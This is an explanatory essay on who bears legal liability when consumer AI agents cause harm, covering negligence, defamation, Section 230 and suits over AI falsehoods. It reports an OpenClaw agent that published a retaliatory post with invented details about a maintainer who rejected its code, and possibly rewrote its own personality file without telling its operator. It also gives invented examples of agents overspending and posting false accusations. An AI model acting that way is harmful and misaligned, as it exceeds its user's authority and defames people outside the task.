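# Who is liable when a consumer AI agent causes harm on a user's behalf

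## The parties to an AI agent's action and the ways each can be made to pay

A consumer AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and acts for a private user by posting, sending email, booking and buying, usually through the user's existing accounts. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for a loss. When an agent's action leaves someone worse off, the loss may be borne by the user, the company that offers the agent, a shop, bank or website in between, or the victim, if nobody else has to pay. Courts decide who must pay mostly under rules older than the software, such as contract law, accident law, defamation law, product liability and the rules on card payments.

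Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot still has to send a letter or make a payment themselves, and may notice the mistake first. An agent does these things for the user, so nobody reads the wording or sees the price beforehand unless the product's designers have built in a pause for review.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 as a feature of ChatGPT for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 plan and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. Each one has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users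 worldwide*). With permission, it can fill in saved passwords. OpenAI suggests, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, that a Dot could, for example, notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves.

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, and it is free for most uses. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

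Counts of accounts overstate use. Some weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal Meta data that reporters saw for The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. With that many users, rare errors would still happen often. If each person set one task a week and one task in 10,000 went wrong (an invented rate), there would be 300 failures a week.

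### Two invented examples

In the review example, a homeowner has paid a builder for a new kitchen and thinks the work is poor. She tells her agent to get her a refund. She has let the agent use her email and her account on a review site without asking her each time. The agent emails the builder, who refuses to pay. It then posts a review under her name saying the builder has a conviction for fraud, though he has no convictions at all. Two customers read the review and cancel their orders. The homeowner never asked for a review, and first hears of it when the builder's lawyer writes to her.

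In the ticket example, a user asks his agent for two concert tickets and sets a limit of $400 for the pair. The agent uses his saved card to buy two non-refundable tickets for $1,900, which is $1,500 over the limit. He had given it standing permission to buy, and he did not see the total before the payment went through. The seller received an ordinary order with valid card details and delivered the tickets.

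If the products work as OpenAI and Meta describe them, neither example should happen in quite this way. Before a Dot pays, its user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions, which Meta says include sending an email and making a purchase. With either product, the ticket example would happen only if a check failed or the user tapped "approve" without reading.

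*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta's executives said people who must approve every small step start to approve by reflex. Muse therefore asks for approval of more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks run once the user has authorised them. The checks may also become fewer, because OpenAI, according to Steele, aims to give agents more control over purchases in time.

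### Who controls what

The user chooses the task, the spending limit and the permissions. On Muse, a user can let the agent read mail but not send it, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period. But the user cannot control how the software turns an instruction such as "up to $400" into a series of clicks.

That is largely up to the agent provider, the company that offers the agent as a product. Its engineers decide which actions need approval, what the approval screen shows, and which limits apply regardless of what the model does. At Meta, a separate program called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet and allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Such a program could compare the total at checkout with the user's limit and stop the $1,900 purchase. The false review would be much harder to catch, because the program would have to check whether a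 particular builder has a criminal record. But it could hold back any post that accuses a named person of a crime until the user had read it.

The model developer trained the underlying model, so it has the most influence over how reliably the agent keeps to a limit and how likely it is to invent a criminal conviction. For Dots and Muse, the provider and the developer are the same company. Forlini reports that OpenAI now routes a Dot's tasks among several of its own models, some of them cheaper to run than its flagship, so OpenAI also chooses the model for each task. When a start-up builds its agent on another firm's model, the start-up is the provider and the other firm is the developer, and each can blame the other. If someone runs open-source agent software at home, the agent may have no provider.

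The merchant or website sets the price and refund terms and decides whether to admit agents. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Other sellers want the business that agents bring. When OpenAI introduced an earlier shopping feature in 2025, it said in a press release that the merchant would handle orders, payment and fulfilment, while ChatGPT "simply acts as the user's AI agent", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. That wording puts ChatGPT on the buyer's side of the sale, though "agent" in a press release may not have its legal meaning. In the review example, the website is the review site, which publishes the post and can take it down.

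The card network and the bank that issued the card can cap spending, refuse a transaction and rule on a dispute afterwards. Neither OpenAI's nor Meta's agent receives the card number. ChatGPT Wallet substitutes a payment token, and Meta's Muse can pay with a one-time card from Link, a service of the payment company Stripe. OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that a card's existing protections carry over to eligible disputes.

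How far those protections go depends on what the bank asks. According to Fortune (2026), a Visa executive said the network would ask whether the consumer really intended an agent's purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly, as it would for any other purchase. In the ticket example, the merchant processed the purchase correctly, but the user's intention is harder to settle because he wanted tickets, just not these. The bank can see the amount and the seller's name in an ordinary card payment, but nothing about the $400.

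The builder has no control over any of this. He did not set the task or grant any permission, and he could not see the review before his customers did.

He also cannot see the logs, which are likely to be the best evidence of what went wrong. Muse gives its user a full audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and a Dot's profile lists its current and finished tasks. A stranger would normally need a court order to see either. Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts the agent's whole workspace with a key only the user holds. This would improve privacy, as Meta says, but Meta could not then open the workspace even for a court, and a builder suing Meta might depend on the homeowner for his evidence.

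### Harm to the user and harm to a stranger

The ticket example is a case of first-party harm, in which the agent's own user bears the loss. Such losses can also occur without a purchase. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described on X how an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email. The review example is a case of third-party harm. A third party is anyone the agent harms who has no contract with its provider.

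The difference decides what kind of claim the victim can bring. A contract claim rests on a promise, and generally only the parties to the contract can bring one. The ticket buyer accepted the provider's terms of service, so he can argue that the provider broke them, and the provider can invoke any limits on liability they contain. A tort claim rests on a duty that the law imposes whether or not anyone promised anything. Hitting a pedestrian is a tort, and so is defamation, which is telling others something false that damages a person's reputation.

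The builder has to sue the provider in tort, because his contract for the kitchen is with the homeowner. Unlike the ticket buyer, he never agreed to the provider's terms, so a clause limiting its liability does not ordinarily bind him. The ticket buyer might also prefer to sue in tort, to get around such a clause. But his is a pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property, and courts are reluctant to award damages for that in an ordinary accident claim.

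### Three grounds of liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. If a driver looks at her phone and hits a cyclist, the cyclist must prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she drove less carefully than a reasonable person would, and that this caused his injury. He would probably lose if her brakes had instead failed without warning the day after a service. With an AI agent, the dispute is over what reasonable care required. Perhaps the homeowner should not have given the agent free use of her review account, and perhaps the provider should have tested how the agent behaves when a refund request fails.

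Under strict liability, the defendant's care makes no difference. If a bottle of lemonade bursts in a customer's hand because of a flaw in the glass, the bottler pays even if it inspected every bottle. The customer still has to prove that the bottle was defective and that the defect injured her. Defects are harder to define in software, since a model that follows spending limits 9,999 times in 10,000 may be as reliable as anyone knows how to make it.

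Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another commits while acting for them. If a pizzeria's courier negligently runs a red light on a delivery and injures a pedestrian, the pizzeria has to pay as well as the courier, however carefully it chose and trained him, because he was doing its work at the time. It would owe nothing for a crash on his day off. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because it requires a wrong by whoever is doing the work, and the law has no settled way of treating software as a wrongdoer.

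Nobody can sue the agent, because a defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or a body, such as a company or a city, that the law treats as one. A company has a registered name, an address for court papers and assets from which to pay. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, Keverenge reports, but a judgment against a Dot would be worthless because it will own nothing and the money it spends will be its user's.

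Anyone harmed must therefore bring a claim against one or more of the people and companies involved with the agent. The builder can sue the homeowner and the provider together, and if both are liable, a court can divide the damages between them. He has a practical reason to include the provider, because the homeowner may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay a court award.

### Why it matters who pays

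Whoever pays for a loss has a reason to prevent it, up to the point where prevention costs more than the loss. Suppose an agent overspends by $1,500 on one purchase in 10,000, an average of 15 cents a purchase. A check on the total would cost the provider 2 cents a purchase and stop nearly all of the overspending. A provider that has to refund its users would save about 13 cents a purchase by adding the check. If users bear the loss, the provider would spend 2 cents and gain only the goodwill of customers who might otherwise leave. The provider may even profit from the error. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and if that fee rises with the price, Meta would earn more from a $1,900 order than from a $400 one. Liability only gives a party a useful incentive if it has the money to pay and some means of preventing the harm. A bank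 that must refund the tickets cannot rewrite the agent, though it can refuse the agent's payments or charge more for handling them.

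## An agent attacks a software maintainer: what the person running it owes

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer after he rejected its code. As in the review example, the agent wrote about a stranger, and its user says they never saw the text. The programmer documented the affair in detail, and the user later explained how they had set up the agent. No court has ruled on the case, so the user's liability depends on how ordinary defamation law applies.

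### The rejected code and the post

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on the incident, Shambaugh writes that AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required a human who understood the change to vouch for any new code.

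The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines. According to Willison (2026), it picked a task the project had labelled a "good first issue" and proposed a small change to speed up the library. Shambaugh closed the pull request because the task was meant for human beginners. He explains that he had spent longer writing up the task for them than the change itself would have taken him.

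The agent then searched his record on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", put it on its own website and linked to it under the closed request. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and said he was insecure and trying to protect "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent listed its steps under the heading "Counterattack" and complained that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but refused the agent's 36% speed-up.

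The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his.

### What the operator disclosed

The agent's user, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, eventually wrote an anonymous account, which Shambaugh reprints in part. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They gave it a separate virtual machine and its own accounts. They told it to set up a website and blog often, so that they could read about its work there instead of getting messages.

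The operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. (One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.) After the agent passed on the hostile reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional", and then let it run until six days after the attack. The operator apologised only conditionally, "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

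The operator also released the agent's personality file, a page of plain English called SOUL.md that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session. The file described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and encouraged it to hold strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it. Its "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

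It is unclear whether the operator or the agent wrote the more combative lines. OpenClaw's standard file includes text inviting the agent to edit it. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared. They assumed the file had gradually changed after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh thinks some lines, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", are too badly spelled for a model to have written, while others read like AI writing. The file also included an instruction to tell the user about any change to it, so either the agent ignored that instruction or the operator had notice of the changes.

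All this rests on the word of an anonymous operator. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack by itself, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The best evidence for autonomy is a record of the agent's GitHub activity, which Shambaugh compiled with a reader's help. It shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and publishing the attack eight hours in. But the operator has released no logs and could have sent the agent instructions at any point. An operator who ordered the attack would be responsible for it, like anyone who gets someone else to publish a libel. Responsibility is harder to determine if the operator's account is true, which is more likely by Shambaugh's estimate.

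### Whether the post was defamatory

US defamation law has four elements, which a federal court in Maine set out in *Carey v. Mt. Desert Island Hosp.* (1995). First, the claimant must prove a false and defamatory statement about them. A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower the claimant's reputation or deter others from dealing with them. Second, the defendant must have published the statement to someone else without a legal privilege to do so. Third, the defendant must have been at fault, at least through negligence. Fourth, the statement must have caused damage, unless the law does not require proof of damage for that kind of statement.

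A defamation claim over the post is weak on the first element, because only a statement of fact can be false. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law*, a chapter of a legal casebook, explains that an opinion is actionable if it implies undisclosed defamatory facts. "My dentist charges $300 for a filling, so he must be greedy" states the fact behind the opinion, so the reader is free to disagree. "If you knew what I know about my dentist, you'd call him a crook" implies something worse that the reader cannot check.

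Most of the attack on Shambaugh resembles the first remark about the dentist. The agent reported that he had closed the request, then guessed at his motives, introducing the guess with "Here's what I think actually happened". The agent was also right that he closed the request because the contributor was an AI. A court would probably treat calling him insecure or prejudiced on that basis as opinion. His claim would have to rest on the invented details, and he would need to show that at least one was both false and damaging to his reputation.

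Shambaugh might also struggle to prove much damage. He worries that a future employer will ask a chatbot about him and get the agent's version, but he published his own account quickly and reports that this has worked for now. He knew at once that the author was software, understood how OpenClaw worked and had hours that day to write a reply, advantages that most victims would lack.

### Whether the operator published it

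In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to anyone other than the person it is about. Many people read the post, so the dispute would be over who communicated it to them. The apparent speaker was software, and Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out that the traditional framework assumes an identifiable human speaker.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, defines publication as communicating defamatory material "intentionally or by a negligent act". In *Scott v. Hull* (1970), an Ohio appeals court quoted that definition and a general rule that anyone who requests, procures or aids the publication of a libel is also liable.

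Shambaugh could argue that the operator published intentionally. The operator had the agent build a website, told it to blog about its dealings on GitHub and dismissed its questions about how to reply. On this view, the operator is like a newspaper owner who prints a columnist's work without reading it. The operator would answer that they had asked for reports about code, and that nobody can intend to communicate a statement they do not know exists. The Restatement partly supports this answer, because it ties intent to an act done for the purpose of communicating the defamatory matter.

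Negligence looks like the better way to show that the operator published the statement. Someone who carelessly leaves a defamatory letter open on a shared desk may publish it, but that person usually knows what the letter says. The operator's careless act would be setting up a machine to write and post things that nobody had read, and it is an open question whether this is enough. The American Law Institute's *Torts: Defamation and Privacy*, which will replace the old Restatement's rules on defamation, will cover issues raised by the internet. Its first draft, produced in 2026, deals with publication.

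Australian law is tougher on this point. In 2021 the High Court of Australia held that media companies had published the comments readers left on their Facebook pages, even though the companies had not intended to communicate anything defamatory. An operator who sets up a blog for an agent has contributed at least as much to its posts as those companies did to the comments.

The operator could also arguably be liable for leaving the post up, regardless of who wrote it or why. Once the agent had reported the bad reaction, the operator could have read the attack and taken it down. In a 1952 California case, a tavern owner learned that someone had written a sexual slur and a woman's phone number on the restroom wall, and he left it there. The appeals court held that a jury should decide whether he had negligently republished the libel, according to a later opinion reproduced by Alexi, a legal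 research service.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that courts should extend this duty to people who learn that their own online posts are libellous. Public Citizen's *Is there a duty to reconsider a report* replies that the authority for such a duty is weaker than he suggests, and that a few federal district courts have rejected it. Even if the duty exists, Shambaugh would have to prove what the operator knew. Telling the agent to be more professional shows that the operator had heard about a dispute, but not that they had read the post or knew parts of it were false.

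### Careless setup and careless supervision

The fault element concerns how carefully the defendant behaved. A politician or celebrity has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A private person who can show an actual loss may only have to prove negligence, as Volokh told Lawfare. Shambaugh was a volunteer maintainer, so a court would probably treat him as a private person.

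New Jersey Courts' *Charge 3.11B*, a standard instruction that judges read to juries, describes negligence as failing to find out that a statement was false before communicating it. The operator checked nothing, but they could not have checked a statement they had not seen, so a court would have to look at their earlier decision to let the agent write about real people without review.

The operator's natural defence is that they could not have foreseen the attack. They had asked for bug fixes, and the personality file had a crude rule against being an "asshole". Shambaugh knew of no earlier incident like it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, sets out a general form of this argument: users cannot predict what an agent will do, even though they prompted it, so an agent may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible. But Krook is writing about criminal law, where a conviction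 usually requires intent. Negligence requires less, so the operator could be liable without having foreseen whom the agent would attack, just as a man who lets an untrained dog loose in a park can be liable whoever it bites.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, draws on the law on human helpers. Someone who hires a contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, and an employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for a "frolic" of their own. Yao argues that users of AI agents should often escape liability on similar grounds, and that the claim should then pass to the developer or whoever deployed the system.

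The contractor comparison is unlikely to help this operator much. The personality file shaped how the agent worked as well as what it worked on, and a victim can sue a human contractor but not an OpenClaw agent. Yao does not excuse the operator in this case anyway, and says their liability depends on how much freedom they knew they were giving the agent and whether they disregarded signs of trouble. The main liability could still fall on the developer or deployer if the system let an agent publish damaging claims without review.

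By that test the operator looks careless. The agent was already showing the operator comments and, to judge by the replies, asking how to handle them. By telling it "You respond, dont ask me", the operator gave up a safeguard that took a few minutes a day. There was also a public warning on 4 February, a week before the attack, when Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported that an OpenClaw agent had bombarded a software engineer and his wife with messages and spammed some of his contacts. The report concerned spam rather than libel, but it showed that these agents could send strangers things their users had never approved.

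It matters less who edited the personality file. The complaint is careless setup if the operator wrote the combative lines, or careless supervision if the agent added them, since the operator could have read the file. A jury could still side with the operator, because the file is mild by internet standards and plenty of people might read it without expecting a personal attack.

The defence that nobody could have foreseen this gets weaker with time. By 19 February the security expert Bruce Schneier had linked to a Wall Street Journal article about the affair (Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*). Anyone who gives an agent a blog and a combative personality in December 2026 has had ten months to hear about it. Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for "common knowledge risks", but this is a proposal to reform criminal law and does not describe the rules a US court would apply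 to a libel claim.

### Finding someone to sue

Even if Shambaugh had a good claim, he would need someone to sue. He writes that whoever deployed the agent is responsible for it in theory, but that finding out whose computer it is running on is impossible in practice. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Moltbook asked only for an unverified account on X. Shambaugh did find clues to the operator's location, but he kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

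A US claimant can usually sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a site such as GitHub to hand over account records. Those records might lead to a real person, or only to a throwaway email address. The claimant would then need evidence of what the operator told the agent, and the operator controls most of it. Some states also require claimants to ask for a correction or removal before they can recover certain kinds of damages, according to the Digital Media Law Project. Shambaugh could have sent such a request only to the agent's own accounts, with no assurance that a human would read it.

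The companies and developers behind the software would also be hard to hold liable. OpenClaw, created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, runs locally on each user's machine, as Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. No provider could approve the agent's posts or switch it off. The operator also rotated among models from several companies, so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh would have to find out which model wrote the attack before he could argue that its developer was the speaker. GitHub hosted the post, but federal law largely protects sites from liability for what others publish on them.

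A defamation suit is expensive, Shambaugh's provable losses appear small, and a hobbyist may have little money to pay damages. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make agents identifiable, trace them to their owners and hold operators liable, with platforms required to enforce these rules. With traceability, a victim would know whom to sue, but still couldn't collect damages from an operator who can't afford to pay them.

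### The builder's claim against the homeowner

The builder in the review example can start a claim much more easily. He knows who the homeowner is, because he fitted her kitchen and the review appeared under her name. The claim that he was convicted of fraud is a statement of fact that anyone can check against court records, and it is false. An accusation of fraud also bears on his fitness for his trade, and in some cases of that kind the law presumes damage. He may not need that presumption, because he can point to two cancelled orders.

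Publication is easier to dispute. The homeowner can argue that she asked for a refund and never asked for a review. The builder can reply that she gave the agent standing access to her review-site account, which is mainly used to publish reviews. Readers also had good reason to think she had written the review.

The outcome would probably depend on whether she was careless. She is more sympathetic than MJ Rathbun's operator because she gave a consumer product an ordinary task, without building an agent or giving it a combative personality. A court might also expect less technical knowledge from her than from someone who runs open-source agents on a virtual machine. But it counts against her that she was in a dispute with the builder and had let the agent use the account without asking her each time. She could have kept approval switched on for public posts, and approving each one would have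 taken a few seconds.

The permission screen from the homeowner's provider would be important evidence. Yao argues that a user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode after a specific warning may bear more of the blame. But permission to send replies does not cover inventing accusations, and Yao would still call the design defective if the provider relied on such general consent. A screen with the wording "may post public reviews in your name without showing you" would therefore weaken her case more than one with "can use your accounts".

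Her position changes when the lawyer's letter arrives, because she now knows about the review and can delete it. If she leaves it up after learning that the builder has no convictions, she starts to look like the tavern owner. Deleting it at once would limit the harm but not undo the two cancellations.

If a jury decides that she took reasonable care, the builder loses his case against her even though the accusation was false. He would then have to recover his losses from the company behind the agent.

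## Suits over false AI statements and the limits of Section 230

No US court appears to have ruled yet on whether an agent provider is liable for a libel that its agent posted. But people have sued over false statements in chatbot answers, search summaries and AI-written adverts. The builder's claim against the provider in the review example would raise many of the same issues. The provider could argue that a federal statute, Section 230, bars the claim. It could also point to its warnings that AI makes mistakes, or argue that nobody at the company was at fault.

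### What Section 230 protects

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Almost any website or app counts as an interactive computer service. If a diner posts a libellous review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the review site. A newspaper that printed the same review as a reader's letter could be liable for it. *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) explains that the rule also covers paid advertising, so a court cannot treat a platform as the publisher of what an advertiser wrote.

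Section 230 protects a site only for information provided by "another" information content provider. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A site that helps to create a statement therefore becomes a content provider and loses its protection for that statement. The person who posted it can also be liable, because a statement can have more than one content provider.

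Nearly every site shapes its users' posts in some way, such as by choosing the font, so courts ask whether the site contributed materially to what makes a post unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, gave the example of a user's message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork". A site that corrected the spelling would keep its Section 230 protection, but one that deleted "not" would lose it because the deletion would create the libel.

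### Whether AI output is the company's own content

The argument against giving AI companies Section 230 protection is that nobody else wrote the false statement. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, the claim is in neither the user's question nor any web page, so it can only have come from the company's system. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, takes this side and discusses why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

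The argument for immunity is that the user prompted the output and the model drew on other people's text. Meta has invoked Section 230 for adverts that its AI tools generated from advertisers' ideas. Google has argued in Germany, where Section 230 does not apply, that it does not adopt the third-party content in its AI summaries as its own.

Either argument could succeed in some cases. If a user asks a chatbot to put "my dentist is a thief" into formal English, the accusation comes from the user. If a search engine copies a sentence from a web page, the sentence comes from the page. But neither argument justifies immunity for a company when its own model made up the claim.

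The most direct US ruling on this is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. The claimants lost money in a pump-and-dump, a fraud in which promoters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. They had seen the scheme advertised on Facebook and Instagram. According to the complaint, the scammers used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates further text and images from an advertiser's message to make it more effective.

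Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' inspiration, but held that the wording was "still the creation of Meta". Law professor Eric Goldman quotes the main passage in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about a similar fraud. The claimants alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' adverts, but not that Meta had helped to write them. He held that Section 230 protects a platform that only helps to distribute someone else's content.

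*Bouck* is a limited precedent. Seeborg had to assume the claimants' allegations were true, so he decided only that Meta would lose its immunity if they proved them. Another judge in the same district had reached a similar conclusion in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), according to the law firm Finnegan, but neither ruling binds other courts.

Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* case in June 2026, before the claimants could prove their allegations, under a federal statute that bars many securities suits based on state law. The claimants had argued that Section 230 did not protect Meta because it helped to write the adverts. That argument triggered the statute, because it meant they were suing under state law over Meta's own false statements about shares. The statute would not block a builder's libel suit.

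One reading of *Bouck*, suggested on Eric Goldman's blog, is that Section 230 does not protect an AI company when its model produces new material, such as an invented fact, but may still protect it when the model repeats text word for word. AI companies seem to expect little help from the statute in libel cases. OpenAI and Google fought the two best-known US suits, *Walters* and *Starbuck*, on other grounds.

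### A reader who knew about the errors

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely said the case accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court refused to dismiss his claim, as OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2025) note, so the two sides gathered evidence. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, ruling that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide.

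The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The tool displayed warnings about errors, and the ABA Journal reports that the journalist had seen them. He did not believe the accusation and never published it.

Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) called this "actual malice", though it does not require spite. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things. But he had no evidence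 that anyone at OpenAI had reason to think this particular answer would be false.

He could not prove negligence either. Gibson Dunn, another firm that acted for OpenAI, attributes this to the company's industry-leading work on reducing invented answers and its efforts to warn users about them. That reasoning protects careful companies, because negligence would amount to strict liability if releasing any model that sometimes errs were negligent. But judging a company against its competitors would also excuse carelessness common to the whole industry.

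Finally, Walters could recover no damages. Only one person had read the accusation, and he had not believed it.

*Walters* does not establish that a disclaimer always defeats a libel claim, because Cason looked at what one sceptical reader had seen and thought. A less careful reader might have believed the summary and cancelled a contract with Walters. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) concludes from the case that a victim has a better chance of winning against a newspaper that prints an AI falsehood than against the company whose tool produced it. AEI considers this good policy because it encourages companies to warn users and improve their models. Its argument depends on a journalist being able to check the claim before it spreads further.

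### Public figures who complained first

Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI tools generated between August and October 2025. They included accusations of rape, an invented criminal record and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of them is true. The judge, Adams (2026), denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026.

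Google assumed, for that motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on the point. She also had to apply Delaware's unusually generous test, which lets a case proceed if the claimant could possibly win on the facts alleged. Federal courts require somewhat more.

Google first argued that Starbuck had not shown publication, because he had not identified who received the statements. Starbuck answered that two people had asked him about accusations they had seen in output from Google's AI. He also relied on a chatbot's statement that Google's tools had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on it for this figure. Adams replied that on a motion to dismiss she could not assume in Google's favour that the figure was false.

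The figure is very likely made up too, since a chatbot does not normally have access to other people's conversations. Adams left that to be tested later and acknowledged that Starbuck may struggle to prove who received the statements.

The parties agreed for purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Part of his case is another chatbot "admission", that Google deliberately engineered its AI to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, singles out this theory as "sensational", the word Adams also used. Adams let the theory stand for now because no one had yet gathered evidence about how the tool works or what prompted the answer.

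His warnings to Google are better evidence. He complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him about it. He then wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. If those letters listed the same falsehoods and the people responsible did nothing, he could argue that Google knew they were false. The court did not have the letters, so nobody can yet say how specific they were.

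Even then, he has to link the knowledge to particular people, because a claimant suing a company must prove the state of mind of the individuals responsible for the publication. For a newspaper article, those might be a reporter and an editor. Nobody at Google wrote or approved the statements about Starbuck, and Adams noted that little case law applies the rule to an AI system. She would not rule out that Google's lawyers were among the people responsible.

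Google also relied on its disclaimers to argue that no reasonable person would have believed the statements and to rebut actual malice. Adams refused to consider the disclaimers yet because she had no evidence of their wording, their prominence or which users saw them. She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled after the parties had gathered that evidence. She added that a claimant in Delaware does not have to prove that the recipient believed the statement.

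A federal judge in Illinois has taken a similar approach to disclaimers. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. They allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from treating the summaries as fact, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). In September 2026 the judge let part of the case continue and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

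Keene must also prove actual malice, and he too relies on having complained to Google. His amended complaint of 14 October alleges that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" in 2025 and that new false statements appeared as late as September 2026. The later statements differed from the first ones. Because a model can produce many variations of the same accusation, a court will have to decide whether a warning about one gives the company knowledge of the next.

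### A business with cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer whose legal name is LTL LED, is in a position closer to the builder's. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The summary cited several web pages, but according to the complaint, none of them contained the claim. One customer read about the supposed lawsuit on Google and pulled out of a $150,000 contract, even though Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claim was false.

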